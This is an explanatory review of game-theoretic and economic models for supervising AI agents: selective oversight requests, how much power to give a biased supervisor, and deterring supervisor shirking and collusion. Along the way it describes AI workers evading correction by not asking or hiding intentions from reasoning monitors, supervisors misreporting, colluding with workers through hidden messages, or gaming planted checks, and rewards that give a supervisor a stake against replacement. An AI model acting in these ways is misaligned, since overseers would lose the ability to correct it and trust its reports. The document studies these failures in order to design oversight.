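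The theorem doesn't guarantee that learning will find this policy. In the first version of the crossing, ask and oversee is an equilibrium, but so is play and trust, because either agent would lose by switching alone. The robot would lose 1 by asking a supervisor that trusts it, and the supervisor would lose 2 by overseeing a robot that never asks. A fully shared reward has the same problem, and the convergence result for potential games allows learning to settle on either equilibrium.

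Which equilibrium training reaches therefore depends on where the agents start. At the crossing, asking benefits the robot only if the supervisor oversees more than 10% of the time, and overseeing benefits the supervisor only if the robot asks more than 20% of the time. A larger penalty for harm lowers both thresholds, which makes it easier for training to reach the safe equilibrium.

### A gridworld with a clumsy supervisor

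Overman and Bayati first tested the shared reward on a 15 × 15 grid of four rooms. They trained a worker to reach the opposite corner, froze its policy, and declared a random 25% of the open squares off limits. The frozen policy often crossed these squares. Its average return on the original task was about 5.17.

They then trained the gate and the supervisor separately, with penalties of 50 for a violation, 0.1 for asking and 0.05 for overseeing. The supervisor knew which actions were unsafe but not how to reach the goal. If the worker asked and the supervisor oversaw, the system took a random safe action.

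The violation rate started high and fell to zero during the 10,000 training iterations. Both agents intervened often at first. After about 3,500 iterations, they began leaving the worker alone on safe squares and asking and overseeing near forbidden ones. The worker still reached the goal reliably, but random detours lowered its task return below that of the unsafe policy, the only baseline.

The large penalty for entering a forbidden square probably made the agents unlikely to settle into never asking and never overseeing. If the worker's next move is certain to enter a forbidden square, asking is worthwhile as long as the supervisor oversees more than 0.2% of the time, because the penalty of 0.1 for asking is 0.2% of the penalty of 50 for entering the square.

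The paper's formal bounds are weaker than this result. A later theorem guarantees safety if λ exceeds (c_ask + c_over)/((1 − γ)η), where η is the smallest chance of a violation under any joint policy that isn't completely safe. With the gridworld's γ of 0.99, the threshold is 15/η, so a penalty of 50 is large enough only if every unsafe policy causes a violation more than 30% of the time. The proof also counts a late violation in full, even though a violation after 100 steps has only 37% of its full weight in the discounted reward. A separate bound limits the loss in task performance to 100 times the largest loss from a single correction. If that largest loss were only 0.06, the bound would exceed the worker's original return.

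A second test came closer to a supervisor with its own reward. Asking lowered only the worker's reward, by 0.05, and overseeing lowered only the supervisor's, by 0.5, while each violation still lowered both by 50. Violations again fell to zero, with the worker asking at about 40% of steps and the supervisor overseeing at about 32%. The ask-burden condition no longer holds in this setup, so Overman and Bayati rely on an approximate guarantee for agents whose rewards differ by small private amounts. It limits how much the supervisor can lose when the worker switches to play, but with these numbers the limit is 200, equal to the penalty for four violations.

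### Language models that learn when to ask

The larger experiment used ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 scenarios in which a language model uses tools such as email on a user's behalf. Claude Opus 4.5 converted each scenario into a small Markov game with about ten states. On average, two of these states involved a risky decision. Going ahead without oversight at a risky decision had a 70% to 95% chance of causing a violation, which carried a penalty of 18 to 50. No violation happened if the worker asked for oversight and the supervisor provided it. Each request and each act of oversight carried a penalty of 3.

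In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to give party guests access to a smart lock but doesn't say when it should end. The assistant can safely search for the invitation email, but choosing who gets access and for how long is risky.

The worker and the supervisor were two copies of Qwen3-30B, a model with about 30 billion parameters. Each trained its own small set of additional weights on the shared reward. The training set had 114 scenarios and the test set had the other 30. These are the average rates across the ten runs that the paper counts as successful:

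| | Early in training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Worker asks at risky decisions | about 85% | 99.2% |
| Supervisor oversees at risky decisions | about 85% | 99.8% |
| Worker asks in safe states | 40–50% | 3.9% |
| Supervisor oversees in safe states | 40–50% | 2.7% |

One run still asked in 19.3% of safe states. The average test reward over the last 50 iterations of each run was 8.6.

The conference abstract claims that the method reduces safety violations, but the paper gives no violation rate for this experiment. The table allows a rough estimate. If the two models chose independently, they would fail to coordinate on about 28% of risky decisions early in training and 1% afterwards. With an 80% chance of harm at each failure, violations would fall from about 22% of risky decisions to under 1%.

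The baselines are also limited, because Overman and Bayati calculated them for the smart-lock scenario instead of running them on the test set. Never asking has an expected reward of −32, and always asking and overseeing has about −18. They put selective oversight at about 21, but they calculated the penalties differently for that figure. If each risky decision reduces the reward by 6 and the task stops early 30% of the time, as in their calculation for constant oversight, selective oversight has an expected reward of about 10.5, which is still clearly the best of the three.

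The experiment was easier than real oversight. The prompts included instructions to ask or oversee when a task was ambiguous or risky, which probably explains the high initial rates at risky decisions. The state descriptions often included a note about what information was missing, such as that the user had given no end time. Because oversight always prevented the violation, the supervisor only had to decide when to look, not what to do. The results show that two language models can learn to coordinate when to ask and when to oversee, but they provide little evidence about how well a supervisor would correct a dangerous action.

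### A supervisor that cannot step in uninvited

The supervisor can't stop a worker that doesn't ask, so a worker can avoid correction by not asking. DESTA's supervisor can override any action, but here a supervisor that sees a robot speeding towards a pedestrian can't intervene if the robot has chosen to play rather than ask.

Overman and Bayati reply that people cannot monitor every decision in real time, and that an agent that needs permission for everything is of little practical use. This is a good reason not to require constant oversight, but it doesn't explain why an intervention should fail when the supervisor happens to be watching. A principal could keep the request system for routine decisions and add a forced override for emergencies, although the theorems would not automatically apply to the combined design. Overman and Bayati also acknowledge that someone would have to enforce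 the request system on a highly capable worker, which they consider a significant technical challenge.

### Designing the potential

The guarantee also depends on a potential that ordinary rewards are unlikely to have. *Gradient play in stochastic games* (2021) calls the condition "rather strong" and hard to verify in general. Checking each state separately isn't enough. Leonardos and colleagues showed that a game can have a potential in every state and still lack one overall, because an agent's choice also affects which states come next, and the agents may value those states differently.

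Overman and Bayati treat the conditions as specifications for a designer, who can satisfy them by giving both agents the same reward. This is reasonable for a principal that controls both reward functions, but it removes much of the supervisor's independence, at least from the gate that decides when to ask. It also doesn't cover a supervisor with its own bias. Sharing a reward makes the list of unsafe actions more important, because if the company forgets to list blocking a wheelchair ramp as unsafe, neither agent has any reason to prevent it.

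During training, the agents learn to avoid violations partly by causing some, so they need a safe place to practise. The supervisor must also be able to give useful corrections there. If it can only halt the task, asking prevents harm but stops all progress, and Overman and Bayati acknowledge that this may discourage the worker from asking.

Finally, the model applies the same penalty to every request, however many came before. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each request tires the human reviewer, so that beyond some point more oversight makes a system less safe. Suppose a robot fleet makes 10 dangerous decisions a day. If the robots send 20 requests, including 8 of the dangerous ones, and the reviewer catches 95% of those 8, the reviewer prevents 7.6 harmful actions a day on average. If they send 100 requests, including all 10 dangerous ones, and the tired reviewer catches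 only half of the 10, the number falls to 5.

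## How much power to give a supervisor whose interests are slightly off

A shared reward stops a supervisor and a worker from working against each other, but it doesn't correct a supervisor whose goals differ slightly from the principal's. A principal that cannot remove this bias can still decide what the supervisor may do. Bergemann and colleagues study this choice in a small model where the worker and the supervisor each prefer an outcome a fixed distance from the principal's target.

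### The model

The worker chooses an action a. The right action is θ, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The payoffs are:

- Principal: −(a − θ)²
- Worker: −(a − θ − b)²
- Supervisor: −(a − θ − w)²

The principal therefore wants a to equal θ, the worker prefers θ + b, and the supervisor prefers θ + w. The biases b and w can be positive, negative or zero.

Suppose a delivery robot chooses its speed. The right speed ranges from 10 km/h on the most crowded streets (θ = 0) to 20 km/h on the emptiest (θ = 1), so each 0.1 corresponds to 1 km/h. A robot with b = 0.3 wants to drive 3 km/h too fast, and a supervisor with w = 0.1 wants it to drive 1 km/h too fast. A loss is a payoff without its minus sign. The principal loses 0.01 if the robot is always 1 km/h off and 0.09 if it is always 3 km/h off.

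The worker sees θ and knows its own bias, b. The supervisor sees b, perhaps by reading the worker's written reasoning, but it doesn't see θ and cannot do the task itself. The principal sees neither θ nor b. The principal first decides how much power to give the supervisor. The supervisor then learns b and uses its power, and finally the worker sees θ and acts.

### Three powers

The weakest power is to approve or reject the worker. After approval, the worker chooses θ + b. After rejection, the system takes the fixed action 1/2, or 15 km/h, which is the best choice for a principal that knows nothing about the street. This resembles an override, except that the supervisor doesn't choose the replacement. The average squared distance between 1/2 and θ is 1/12, so the supervisor approves if

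(b − w)² ≤ 1/12 + w².

The principal loses b² if the supervisor approves a robot and 1/12 (about 0.083) if it rejects one. So the principal wants the supervisor to reject any robot more than about 2.9 km/h too fast or too slow. But a supervisor with a w of 0.1 approves robots up to 4.1 km/h too fast and rejects those more than 2.1 km/h too slow.

A supervisor with the second power chooses which actions to permit, and the worker picks the one it prefers. If b is greater than w, the supervisor does best by setting a maximum of 1 + 2w − b. If b is less than w, it does best by setting a minimum of 2w − b. When w is 0.1, the supervisor limits the fast robot (b = 0.3) to 19 km/h. It also makes an unbiased robot (b = 0) drive at least 12 km/h, because that robot is too slow by the supervisor's standard.

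Let d = b − w. If d is between −1/2 and 1/2, the losses are:

- Supervisor: d² − (4/3)|d|³
- Principal: the supervisor's loss + 2wd(1 − 2|d|) + w²

If the worker and the supervisor disagree by 1/2 or more, the supervisor permits only the action w + 1/2. The supervisor then loses 1/12, and the principal loses 1/12 + w².

With the third power, the supervisor chooses a reward r(a) that the worker receives on top of its own payoff. The supervisor's best choice is

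r(a) = −2(b − w)a.

The worker's total payoff then equals −(a − θ − w)² plus terms that don't depend on a, so the worker chooses θ + w. This reward is a penalty of 0.04 per km/h for the fast robot and a bonus of 0.02 per km/h for the unbiased robot, which had been driving at the right speed and now goes 1 km/h too fast. The supervisor loses nothing and the principal loses w², whatever the worker's bias.

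For a supervisor with a w of 0.1, the formulas give these losses:

| | Principal, unbiased robot | Principal, fast robot | Supervisor, unbiased robot | Supervisor, fast robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 0.0900 | 0.0100 | 0.0400 |
| Choose permitted actions | 0.0027 | 0.0633 | 0.0087 | 0.0293 |
| Choose rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0 | 0 |

More power never hurts the supervisor, because each level of power includes the options of the level below. A supervisor that chooses permissions can still permit everything or only the default, and one that chooses rewards can ban an action by giving it an infinite penalty. More power can hurt the principal, though, because the supervisor uses the extra options for its own ends. In the example, more power reduces the principal's loss from the fast robot but increases its loss from the unbiased one.

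### When more power helps the principal

The best power therefore depends on how likely the worker is to be biased. With w still at 0.1, the principal's average losses are:

| Chance that the robot is fast | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.0045 | 0.0090 | 0.0180 |
| Choose permitted actions | 0.0057 | 0.0087 | 0.0148 |
| Choose rewards | 0.0100 | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |

Approval is best for the principal if this chance is below about 9.1%, permissions are best between 9.1% and 12.1%, and rewards are best above that. The supervisor approves both robots here, since it would reject the fast one only if w were below about 0.011. So in the range where approval is best, the principal does best when the supervisor never intervenes.

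The supervisor's own bias works in the opposite direction. If the robot has a 5% chance of being fast, the losses are:

| Supervisor's bias w | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0.0045 | 0.0045 | 0.0045 |
| Choose permitted actions | 0.0032 | 0.0038 | 0.0057 |
| Choose rewards | 0.0025 | 0.0049 | 0.0100 |

Reward-setting is best for the principal when w is below about 0.058, permissions are best when it is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and approval is best above that. A change of less than 0.3 km/h in the supervisor's preferred speed can therefore shift the principal's best choice from reward-setting, the strongest power, to approval, the weakest.

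If the supervisor would approve every worker anyway, reward-setting is better than approval when w², the square of the supervisor's bias, is less than the average of b², the square of the worker's bias. The principal then replaces the worker's unpredictable bias with the supervisor's smaller, known one.

*A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (Herrmann, Qian and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a similar trade-off between an agent's values and the quality of its information. It proves that a principal should be willing to delegate every possible decision to an agent only if it would agree with the agent's preferences after learning the agent's beliefs and values. Delegating a limited class of decisions can be worthwhile even when the two disagree. In the robot example, the freedom to choose any reward schedule covers a very broad class of decisions, so it makes sense to look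 for narrower classes.

### Narrower choices for the supervisor

The principal could also do without a supervisor and set a speed limit itself. Bergemann and colleagues show that if b is never negative and not too large, the best permission rule is then a single maximum of 1 minus the square root of the average b². If the robot has a 10% chance of being fast, that maximum is about 19 km/h.

Another option is to make rejection less drastic. The fixed speed of 15 km/h is so costly that the supervisor never imposes it on the fast robot. Suppose the supervisor instead chooses between no limit and a limit of 17.5 km/h. With the fast robot, the limit lowers the supervisor's loss from 0.0400 to 0.0350, so it imposes the limit. With the unbiased robot, the limit would raise its loss from 0.0100 to 0.0215, so it leaves the robot alone. The principal's losses, again with a w of 0.1, are:

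| Chance that the robot is fast | 5% | 10% | 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the three powers | 0.0045 | 0.0087 | 0.0100 |
| Fixed limit, no supervisor | 0.0034 | 0.0066 | 0.0128 |
| Supervisor chooses between no limit and 17.5 km/h | 0.0027 | 0.0055 | 0.0109 |

The narrow choice beats the fixed limit in every column, and it beats free reward-setting until the chance of a fast robot reaches about 18%. So the result depends on which options the supervisor has, as well as how many. A supervisor that can choose any permissions uses some of that freedom to make good robots drive faster, which the narrow choice prevents.

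Liang, in *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy*, analyses a related restriction for a minister, a senior official and a junior official with the same kind of payoffs. The minister limits what the senior may permit, and the senior then limits the junior. When the minister knows the junior's bias, this achieves the same result as controlling the junior directly, but only if the senior's bias lies between the minister's and the junior's. With the fast robot, barring the supervisor from permitting more than 17 km/h would reduce the principal's loss from 0.0633 to 0.0540. Such a ceiling doesn't help with the unbiased robot, because the problem there is the supervisor's minimum speed.

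Liang also considers which of two biased officials should hold which post. Suppose a principal has two AI agents with biases of 0.1 and 0.3, and either could do the task. The less biased agent is more useful as the worker, because a worker's bias affects its actions directly. Even if the principal caps what the supervisor may permit, the principal's loss is 0.046 with the less biased agent as worker and 0.054 with it as supervisor. The less biased agent is more useful as supervisor only if the other's bias exceeds about 0.33.

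The principal could also keep the decision and use the agents only as advisers. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (2002) shows that handing control to a better-informed agent is better than taking its advice, provided the conflict of interest is small relative to the principal's uncertainty. Liang finds that this can reverse when the principal can reach the informed agent only through a biased intermediary. Delegation then has to suit the intermediary, and the permissions the intermediary prefers may be worse for the principal than acting on advice the intermediary has filtered.

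### A menu that makes honesty the best policy

Bergemann and colleagues go further with a menu of rewards that removes the principal's loss entirely, even though both agents are biased. The menu has one reward schedule for each possible value of the worker's bias. The supervisor chooses a schedule and so in effect reports a value for that bias, written b̂. Other mechanisms in the paper have agents score one another's reports or earn linked rewards.

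The schedule for b̂ gives the worker these rewards, where A is an action above 1 that the principal fixes in advance:

- −2b̂a for any action a between 0 and 1
- (A − 1)² − 2Ab̂ for the action A
- (A − 1)² − 2(1 − A)b̂ for the action 1 − A
- an infinite penalty for anything else

Within the normal range, the schedule cancels a bias of b̂, so a worker whose true bias is b behaves as if its bias were b − b̂. If the report is accurate, b̂ equals b and the worker chooses θ, which is what the principal wants.

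The two extreme actions, A and 1 − A, deter false reports. The worker's payoff from A minus its payoff from 1 is 2(A − 1)(θ + b − b̂ − 1), so the worker chooses A when θ + b − b̂ is greater than 1. Similarly, it chooses 1 − A when θ + b − b̂ is less than 0. After an accurate report, b̂ equals b, so the worker chooses neither extreme action, apart from ties at the ends of θ's range.

Suppose A is 1.8, so the extreme speeds are 28 and 2 km/h. The robot's bias is 0.3, and the supervisor wants it to drive 1 km/h too fast. The supervisor could report a bias of 0.2, which would leave the robot with an effective bias of 0.1. This works on 90% of streets, but on the emptiest 10%, the robot would prefer to drive faster than 20 km/h, so it would jump to 28 km/h. The supervisor loses 0.0563 on average from this false report and 0.0100 from an accurate one, so it reports accurately.

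The supervisor dislikes the extreme actions, but the reward makes the worker willing to take one after a false report. The supervisor therefore reports accurately and accepts a loss of w², because any false report would bring it a larger loss.

The principal doesn't need to know w or the probability of each worker bias. It needs only a limit W on the size of the supervisor's bias, and must set A above

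1 + W + √(W² + 2W).

The less a principal knows about its supervisor, the more extreme the actions it must include in the menu. For example, the upper extreme speed must exceed about 25.6 km/h if W is 0.1 and 36.2 km/h if W is 0.5.

### When the supervisor misreads the worker

The model assumes that the supervisor reads the worker's bias perfectly, and the truthful menu relies heavily on this. Suppose A is 1.8 and the robot's bias is either 0 or 0.3, so the menu has two schedules. If the supervisor mistakes one robot for the other, the robot drives at an extreme speed on 30% of streets and the principal loses 0.336, about four times the loss from driving at 15 km/h everywhere.

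If the robot has a 10% chance of being fast, the menu is better than the simple choice between no limit and 17.5 km/h only when the supervisor misreads fewer than about 1.7% of robots. Mistakes do much less harm under the simple choice, since a needless limit on an unbiased robot leaves the principal only 0.0052 worse off.

Small errors matter too if the menu has a schedule for every possible bias. If the supervisor's reading is off by 0.015, or 0.15 km/h, the robot goes to an extreme speed on 1.5% of streets and the principal loses about 0.010. This is as much as it would lose by letting a supervisor with a w of 0.1 choose any reward. Without the extreme actions, the principal would lose only about 0.0002 from the same error, but the supervisor would have no reason to report honestly.

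The worker may also try to hide its bias. When the supervisor controls permissions, a fast robot that passes as unbiased faces a minimum speed of 12 km/h, which it never wants to go below, instead of a maximum of 19 km/h. The model rules this out by assuming that the supervisor sees the worker's bias, b, directly. But Bergemann and colleagues cite research in which an AI model trained against a monitor of its written reasoning learned to hide its intentions while still exploiting flaws in its task.

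### When the extreme action is dangerous

The extreme actions deter the supervisor only if the worker can take them. If the robot's motor couldn't exceed 20 km/h, a supervisor that understated its bias would face almost no consequences, and the principal would again get a robot that drives too fast. To keep the supervisor honest, the company would need a robot that can drive at 28 km/h and a reward that sometimes leads it to do so.

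Even after an accurate report, the worker has only a weak incentive to avoid the extreme. On a street where the right speed is 19.5 km/h, it loses only 0.08 by driving at 28. A perfectly rational worker never makes this mistake, but one that occasionally acts at random might. If the worker drove at 28 km/h by mistake 0.6% of the time, the principal would lose more than by letting a supervisor with a w of 0.1 choose any reward.

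The guarantee also fails if the principal underestimates the supervisor's bias. In the two-robot example, a supervisor with a w of 0.4 does better by reporting the fast robot as unbiased, because it will accept some trips at 28 km/h in exchange for faster driving elsewhere. The principal then loses 0.336 whenever the robot is fast. A supervisor that actively wants the extreme outcome can easily use the menu to bring it about.

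One remedy would be an action that the supervisor strongly dislikes but that harms nobody, such as abandoning the delivery. The model has no such action, because any action far enough from θ to deter the supervisor also greatly harms the principal.

### Rational agents and a single round

The menu depends on the supervisor being able to predict how the worker will respond to each schedule. A supervisor that learned this by trial and error would, like the agents in the Oversight Game, need a safe place to practise, because its false reports would lead to the extreme actions.

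Bergemann and colleagues defend modelling AI systems as agents with stable preferences by citing studies in which language models made fairly consistent choices, with larger models choosing more consistently. They also note that measured preferences can depend on the prompt. This is a practical difficulty for the menu, because changing the prompt could move the supervisor's bias beyond the limit the principal assumed.

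Herrmann and colleagues, who also assume rational agents, argue that such models set a lower bound on the difficulty of alignment. If broad delegation is hard when both sides are rational and easy to interpret, it should be harder with opaque systems. This argument supports results that count against delegation, but it doesn't support the truthful menu, whose predicted good outcome can fail to occur if either agent is less rational than the model assumes.

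The model also has only one round. *Friend or Foe* (2025), which studies delegation to an AI that is either fully aligned or fully misaligned, likewise leaves repeated interaction to future work. If the same supervisor and worker meet many times, the worker might not take the extreme action after a false report, in return for lenient treatment later. This would remove the threat that keeps the supervisor honest.

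A principal that deals with the same agents repeatedly can also revise its rules. Knowledge Problem's *What Transactive Energy Already Knows*, a commentary on the model, contrasts a mechanism that its designer fixes once with electricity markets that update prices every few minutes in response to demand. Revision would be useful because a change of a few percentage points in the chance that a robot is fast can change which power is best. But if the principal bases later rules on the supervisor's reports, the supervisor has a new reason to misreport now. The proof covers only the supervisor's payoff in a single round, so it doesn't rule this out.

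### Who enforces the menu

The model also assumes that both agents stay within the rules. The supervisor cannot write its own schedule, and the worker cannot take a banned action. The economist Leonid Hurwicz examined this assumption in his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007). He points out that when an equilibrium is described as self-enforcing, as it sometimes is, because nobody gains by deviating alone, this covers only the moves that the rules allow. Someone may still gain by breaking the rules, so the rules need enforcement, and the enforcers may need guarding too.

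Hurwicz notes that some rules need no human guardian, such as when a device in a car park slashes the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. A speed limit in the robot's motor controller can work similarly. Rewards enforce a rule less easily, because a penalty restrains a worker only if the worker has learned to respond to it, and no training process can apply an infinite penalty. The truthful menu would therefore need a physical block on every speed between 20 and 28 km/h that still let the robot drive at 28. The choice between no limit and 17.5 km/h needs only an ordinary speed limiter, provided the supervisor can only switch it on or off.

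## Keeping a supervisor from neglecting its job or siding with the agents

A supervisor with a fixed bias still does its job, and a principal can allow for the bias when deciding how much power to give it. A supervisor can also shirk, checking carelessly or not at all because checking takes effort. Or it can collude, serving the workers' interests in return for something they give it. Economists have studied both failures in police forces, factories and government agencies, where the people at the top cannot watch everyone.

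### Making the post worth more than a bribe

Becker and Stigler (1974), in *Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and Compensation of Enforcers*, proposed paying enforcers so well that a bribe isn't worth the risk of losing the job. Olken, in *Corruption Lecture*, reduces the model to one equation. An enforcer earns a wage w and could earn v elsewhere. If it takes a bribe b, its employer finds out with probability p, and the enforcer then gets only v. Otherwise it keeps both the wage and the bribe. Honesty and corruption pay equally well when

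w = p × v + (1 − p) × (b + w),

which means that

w − v = b × (1 − p)/p.

If the bribe is 10 and the chance of detection is 20%, the enforcer has to earn 10 × 0.8/0.2 = 40 more than it could elsewhere. If the chance of detection falls to 5%, the premium rises to 190.

Becker and Stigler also suggested selling the job. An enforcer that pays 40 for the job earns no more overall than it would elsewhere, but it still has 40 to lose. In theory, the employer could then charge a huge fee and audit almost nobody. But Olken notes that a large fee gives the employer a reason to dismiss people without cause.

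Olken's field experiment with audits in Indonesian villages that were building roads partly supports the model. Raising the chance of a government audit from 4% to 100% cut missing spending on roads and related projects from about 29% to about 20%. Much of the theft continued, perhaps because an audit didn't guarantee punishment. The auditors found problems in 90% of villages, but mostly faulty paperwork rather than proof of theft. So p in the formula should be the chance that the enforcer loses the post, which can be far lower than the chance of an audit. Officials also hired more of their relatives, which the auditors didn't check.

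The lecture also covers a crackdown on corruption in Buenos Aires hospitals. Hospitals paid 14.6% less for identical supplies when monitoring was most intense, and still paid 9.7% less than before the crackdown once monitoring eased. Better-paid procurement officers paid lower prices only in this later period. This fits the formula if higher pay adds little deterrence when detection is very likely and none when it is very unlikely.

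Instead of a salary, a principal could give an AI supervisor a small reward for every step it stays in its post, and replace it if it takes a bribe. Suppose a bribe is worth 10 to the supervisor, the principal has a 0.2 chance of detecting it, and the supervisor keeps the 10 even if caught. Its future in the post must then be worth at least 10/0.2 = 50 to deter it. A reward of about 0.51 per step is enough with a discount factor of 0.99, but with a factor of 0.9 the supervisor gives much less weight to the future, and the reward has to be about 5.6. Either reward also gives the supervisor a reason to avoid being replaced when it has done nothing wrong, such as when the principal has trained a better one.

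### Side deals that the principal cannot see

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, Tirole (1985) examines what happens when a supervisor and a worker can make a secret deal. In one example, a worker makes pieces, some of them faulty, and the owner sees only that the pieces arrive. The supervisor, an engineer, checks a sample and reports the number of faults.

If the owner can see every payment, a fixed wage is enough to get honest reports from the engineer, who gains nothing by lying. The owner can then base the worker's pay on those reports. But if the worker can pay the engineer in secret, the two can choose whichever report brings in the most money and split it. In this example, that makes the engineer useless, and the owner would do better not to hire one. The engineer becomes useful again if the owner later sees something that depends on quality, such as customer complaints, and ties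 the engineer's pay to it.

Tirole published a fuller model in 1986, in which the principal pays enough to make side deals unprofitable. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004) explains that the principal has to balance these payments against insuring a risk-averse supervisor. Suppose a human inspector values income at its square root and would accept a steady wage of 100, which is worth 10 to the inspector. One site in ten has a fault, and the builder would pay up to 280 to hide it. The inspector can hide a fault but cannot invent one.

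To outbid the builder, the principal pays 81 for a clean site and 361 for a reported fault. The inspector's average value is 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 19 = 10, so it accepts the job, but its average pay rises from 100 to 109. Preventing the bribe costs the principal 9 per site, even though nobody pays one.

Standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, so an AI supervisor trained this way needs no compensation for risk. However, a reward large enough to outbid the workers also makes false reports more attractive, and a supervisor that can report falsely can also extort. Suppose a robot gains 2 from a shortcut, the penalty is 8, and the supervisor checks half of all trips. An honest supervisor deters shortcuts because the average penalty is 4. But suppose a corrupt supervisor accepts 5 from a guilty robot to stay silent and demands 3 from an innocent one. A robot then gives the supervisor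 2.5 on average if it takes the shortcut and 1.5 if it complies. The difference of 1 is too small to deter a robot that gains 2.

A principal can make bribery harder by keeping the supervisor's catch reward secret. If the reward is known to be 4, a robot caught on the square can bribe the supervisor with just over 4. Suppose instead that the reward is 0 or 4 with equal probability, and only the supervisor knows which. A robot that offers almost nothing escapes the penalty of 8 half the time, so it loses about 4 on average. If it offers just over 4, the supervisor always accepts, and the robot again loses about 4. A caught robot therefore loses about as much as before, although the average catch reward has halved.

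The worker may also pay the supervisor, before any inspection, not to monitor it. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this kind of deal to the 1986 model and finds that the principal can ignore it if monitoring is cheap and likely to produce information.

Preventing collusion can make shirking worse. If each inspection costs a supervisor 1 and it gets no reward for catching the robots, it may still inspect in the hope of collecting a bribe of 5. Robots that are caught then at least lose the bribe. If the principal stops the bribes without adding a reward for catching the robots, the supervisor has no reason to inspect.

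Bribes between AI agents need not involve money. Tirole expects most hidden transfers to be non-monetary even among people. A robot could save its supervisor effort by keeping its logs tidy, or overlook the supervisor's faults when it is the robot's turn to review. Secret communication would make such deals easier. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) cites evidence that language-model agents can hide messages to one another in ordinary text.

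### Why not monitor the workers directly?

A principal worried about both failures still has a reason to hire a monitor rather than do the checking itself, which the economist Roland Strausz gave in *Delegation of Monitoring in a Principal-Agent Relationship* (1997). A principal that cannot prove how carefully it monitors is also tempted to shirk, and what it gains from catching a shirking worker depends on that worker's contract. If it hires a monitor, it can set the monitor's reward separately.

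Suppose a company pays a contractor a bonus of 4 for each job but withholds it if an inspection reveals a shortcut. Each inspection costs 1. If the company inspects only when it expects this to save money, the contractor ends up taking shortcuts on 25% of jobs, as in the inspection game. To reduce that to 10%, the company would have to raise the bonus to 10 and pay it on nearly every job. Alternatively, it could keep the bonus at 4 and hire a monitor who earns 10 for each shortcut caught, which would also reduce shortcuts to 10% of jobs. The monitor would find a shortcut in one out of ten inspections, so the company would pay an average of 1 per inspection, the same as it would have spent inspecting the jobs itself.

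The argument is weaker when the principal can commit to an inspection rate. But software that enforces the rate can make a supervisor open a log and can't make it read the log carefully.

### Planted violations

If the workers always comply, a careful supervisor and a lazy one submit identical reports. David Rahman's *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012) proposes that the principal secretly arrange a few violations and reward the supervisor for finding them. The principal knows where these violations are, so it can tell whether the supervisor looked.

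Suppose careful checking costs the supervisor 1 per case, always reveals the truth, and 10% of cases contain a planted violation. No worker commits a real one. The supervisor gets a reward r for each violation it finds and a penalty f for each false report. Its average reward per case depends on what it does:

- If it checks carefully, it gets 0.1r − 1.
- If it never checks and reports every case as clean, it gets 0.
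- If it never checks and reports every case as a violation, it gets 0.1r − 0.9f.

Careful checking beats filing clean reports without checking when the catch reward, r, is above 10, and it beats accusing everybody when the penalty for false reports, f, is above about 1.11. The catch reward alone isn't enough, because with r at 11 and no penalty for false reports, a careful supervisor would get 0.1 per case and one that accused everybody would get 1.1.

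In general, the catch reward must exceed the cost of checking divided by the planted share. The penalty for a false report must exceed the same cost divided by the share of clean cases:

| Share of cases planted | Catch reward must exceed | Penalty for a false report must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 1.01 |
| 10% | 10 | 1.11 |
| 50% | 2 | 2 |

If careful checking finds only 80% of violations and the planted share is 10%, the catch reward must exceed 12.5 and the penalty for a false report must exceed about 1.39. The principal can also split the incentive between rewarding catches and penalising misses. A reward of 6 for a catch and a penalty of 5 for a missed plant give the supervisor as much reason to check as a catch reward of 11 alone.

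Agarwal and colleagues' formula for their auditor gives the same threshold of 10 if the auditor loses nothing from false alarms. In their basic model, though, the auditor takes a loss for a false alarm whenever it audits good work. A loss of 0.5 per false alarm would raise the threshold to 14.5.

This matches the inspection game, where a reward of 10 for each catch left the robots taking shortcuts on 10% of trips. Planted violations replace those real violations, so the supervisor has a reason to inspect even if every robot complies, and its inspections give every robot a reason to comply.

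Planted violations also help the principal measure how many real violations the supervisor misses, which a count of its catches doesn't show. If the supervisor finds 150 of 200 planted violations, the principal can estimate that it misses about a quarter of the real ones, provided that the planted ones resemble them.

### What can go wrong with plants

If the company tells a robot to take the planted shortcut, the robot could tip off the supervisor, which would then earn its catch reward without effort. Inserting false entries into the trip logs avoids this and puts no pedestrians at risk.

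The supervisor may also learn to recognise the plants. Suppose the false entries have an unusual time format, and checking for it takes effort equivalent to 0.1 units of reward per case. With a catch reward of 11, the supervisor gets 1.1 − 0.1 = 1 per case by checking only the format, compared with 0.1 by reading the logs properly. It would catch every plant but miss every real violation. This is a serious risk with AI supervisors because training favours this kind of shortcut, so the company would have to keep varying the plants and compare the supervisor's results with real violations discovered in other ways.

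Planting very few violations and offering a very large reward for catching them makes the incentive harder to learn. Suppose the principal sets the catch reward 20% above the threshold, so that careful checking yields an average gain of 0.2 per case. With plants in 10% of cases, the supervisor's reward per case has a standard deviation of 3.6, and the average gain equals one standard error after about 324 cases. With plants in 1% of cases, the standard deviation is about 11.9, and this takes about 3,560 cases. A supervisor that learns from experience could stop checking long before it had seen enough plants to learn that checking is worthwhile.

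### Where the chain of watchers ends

A person or program has to plant the violations, keep the list secret and hand out the rewards, and it could also shirk or collude. This is Hurwicz's question of who guards the guardians, which leads to an endless chain if every guardian needs another.

Each level of checking can require much less work than the one below it. Suppose a fleet makes 10,000 trips a day and the supervisor has to check 2,600 of them, because 26% was the rate that deterred shortcuts when the company committed to it. If the principal rechecks 1% of these, it has 26 cases to read, few enough for one person. If a recheck always shows whether the supervisor did its work, any penalty above 1/0.01 = 100 makes shirking unprofitable. A second AI supervisor between the person and the first would reduce the person's reading further, but it might collude with the first.

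Theory offers little guidance on the best number of levels. In a student paper based on the 1986 model, Xiong finds that adding a second supervisor above the first can be worthwhile but adding a third above the second is never efficient, though this result depends on the assumptions of one model.

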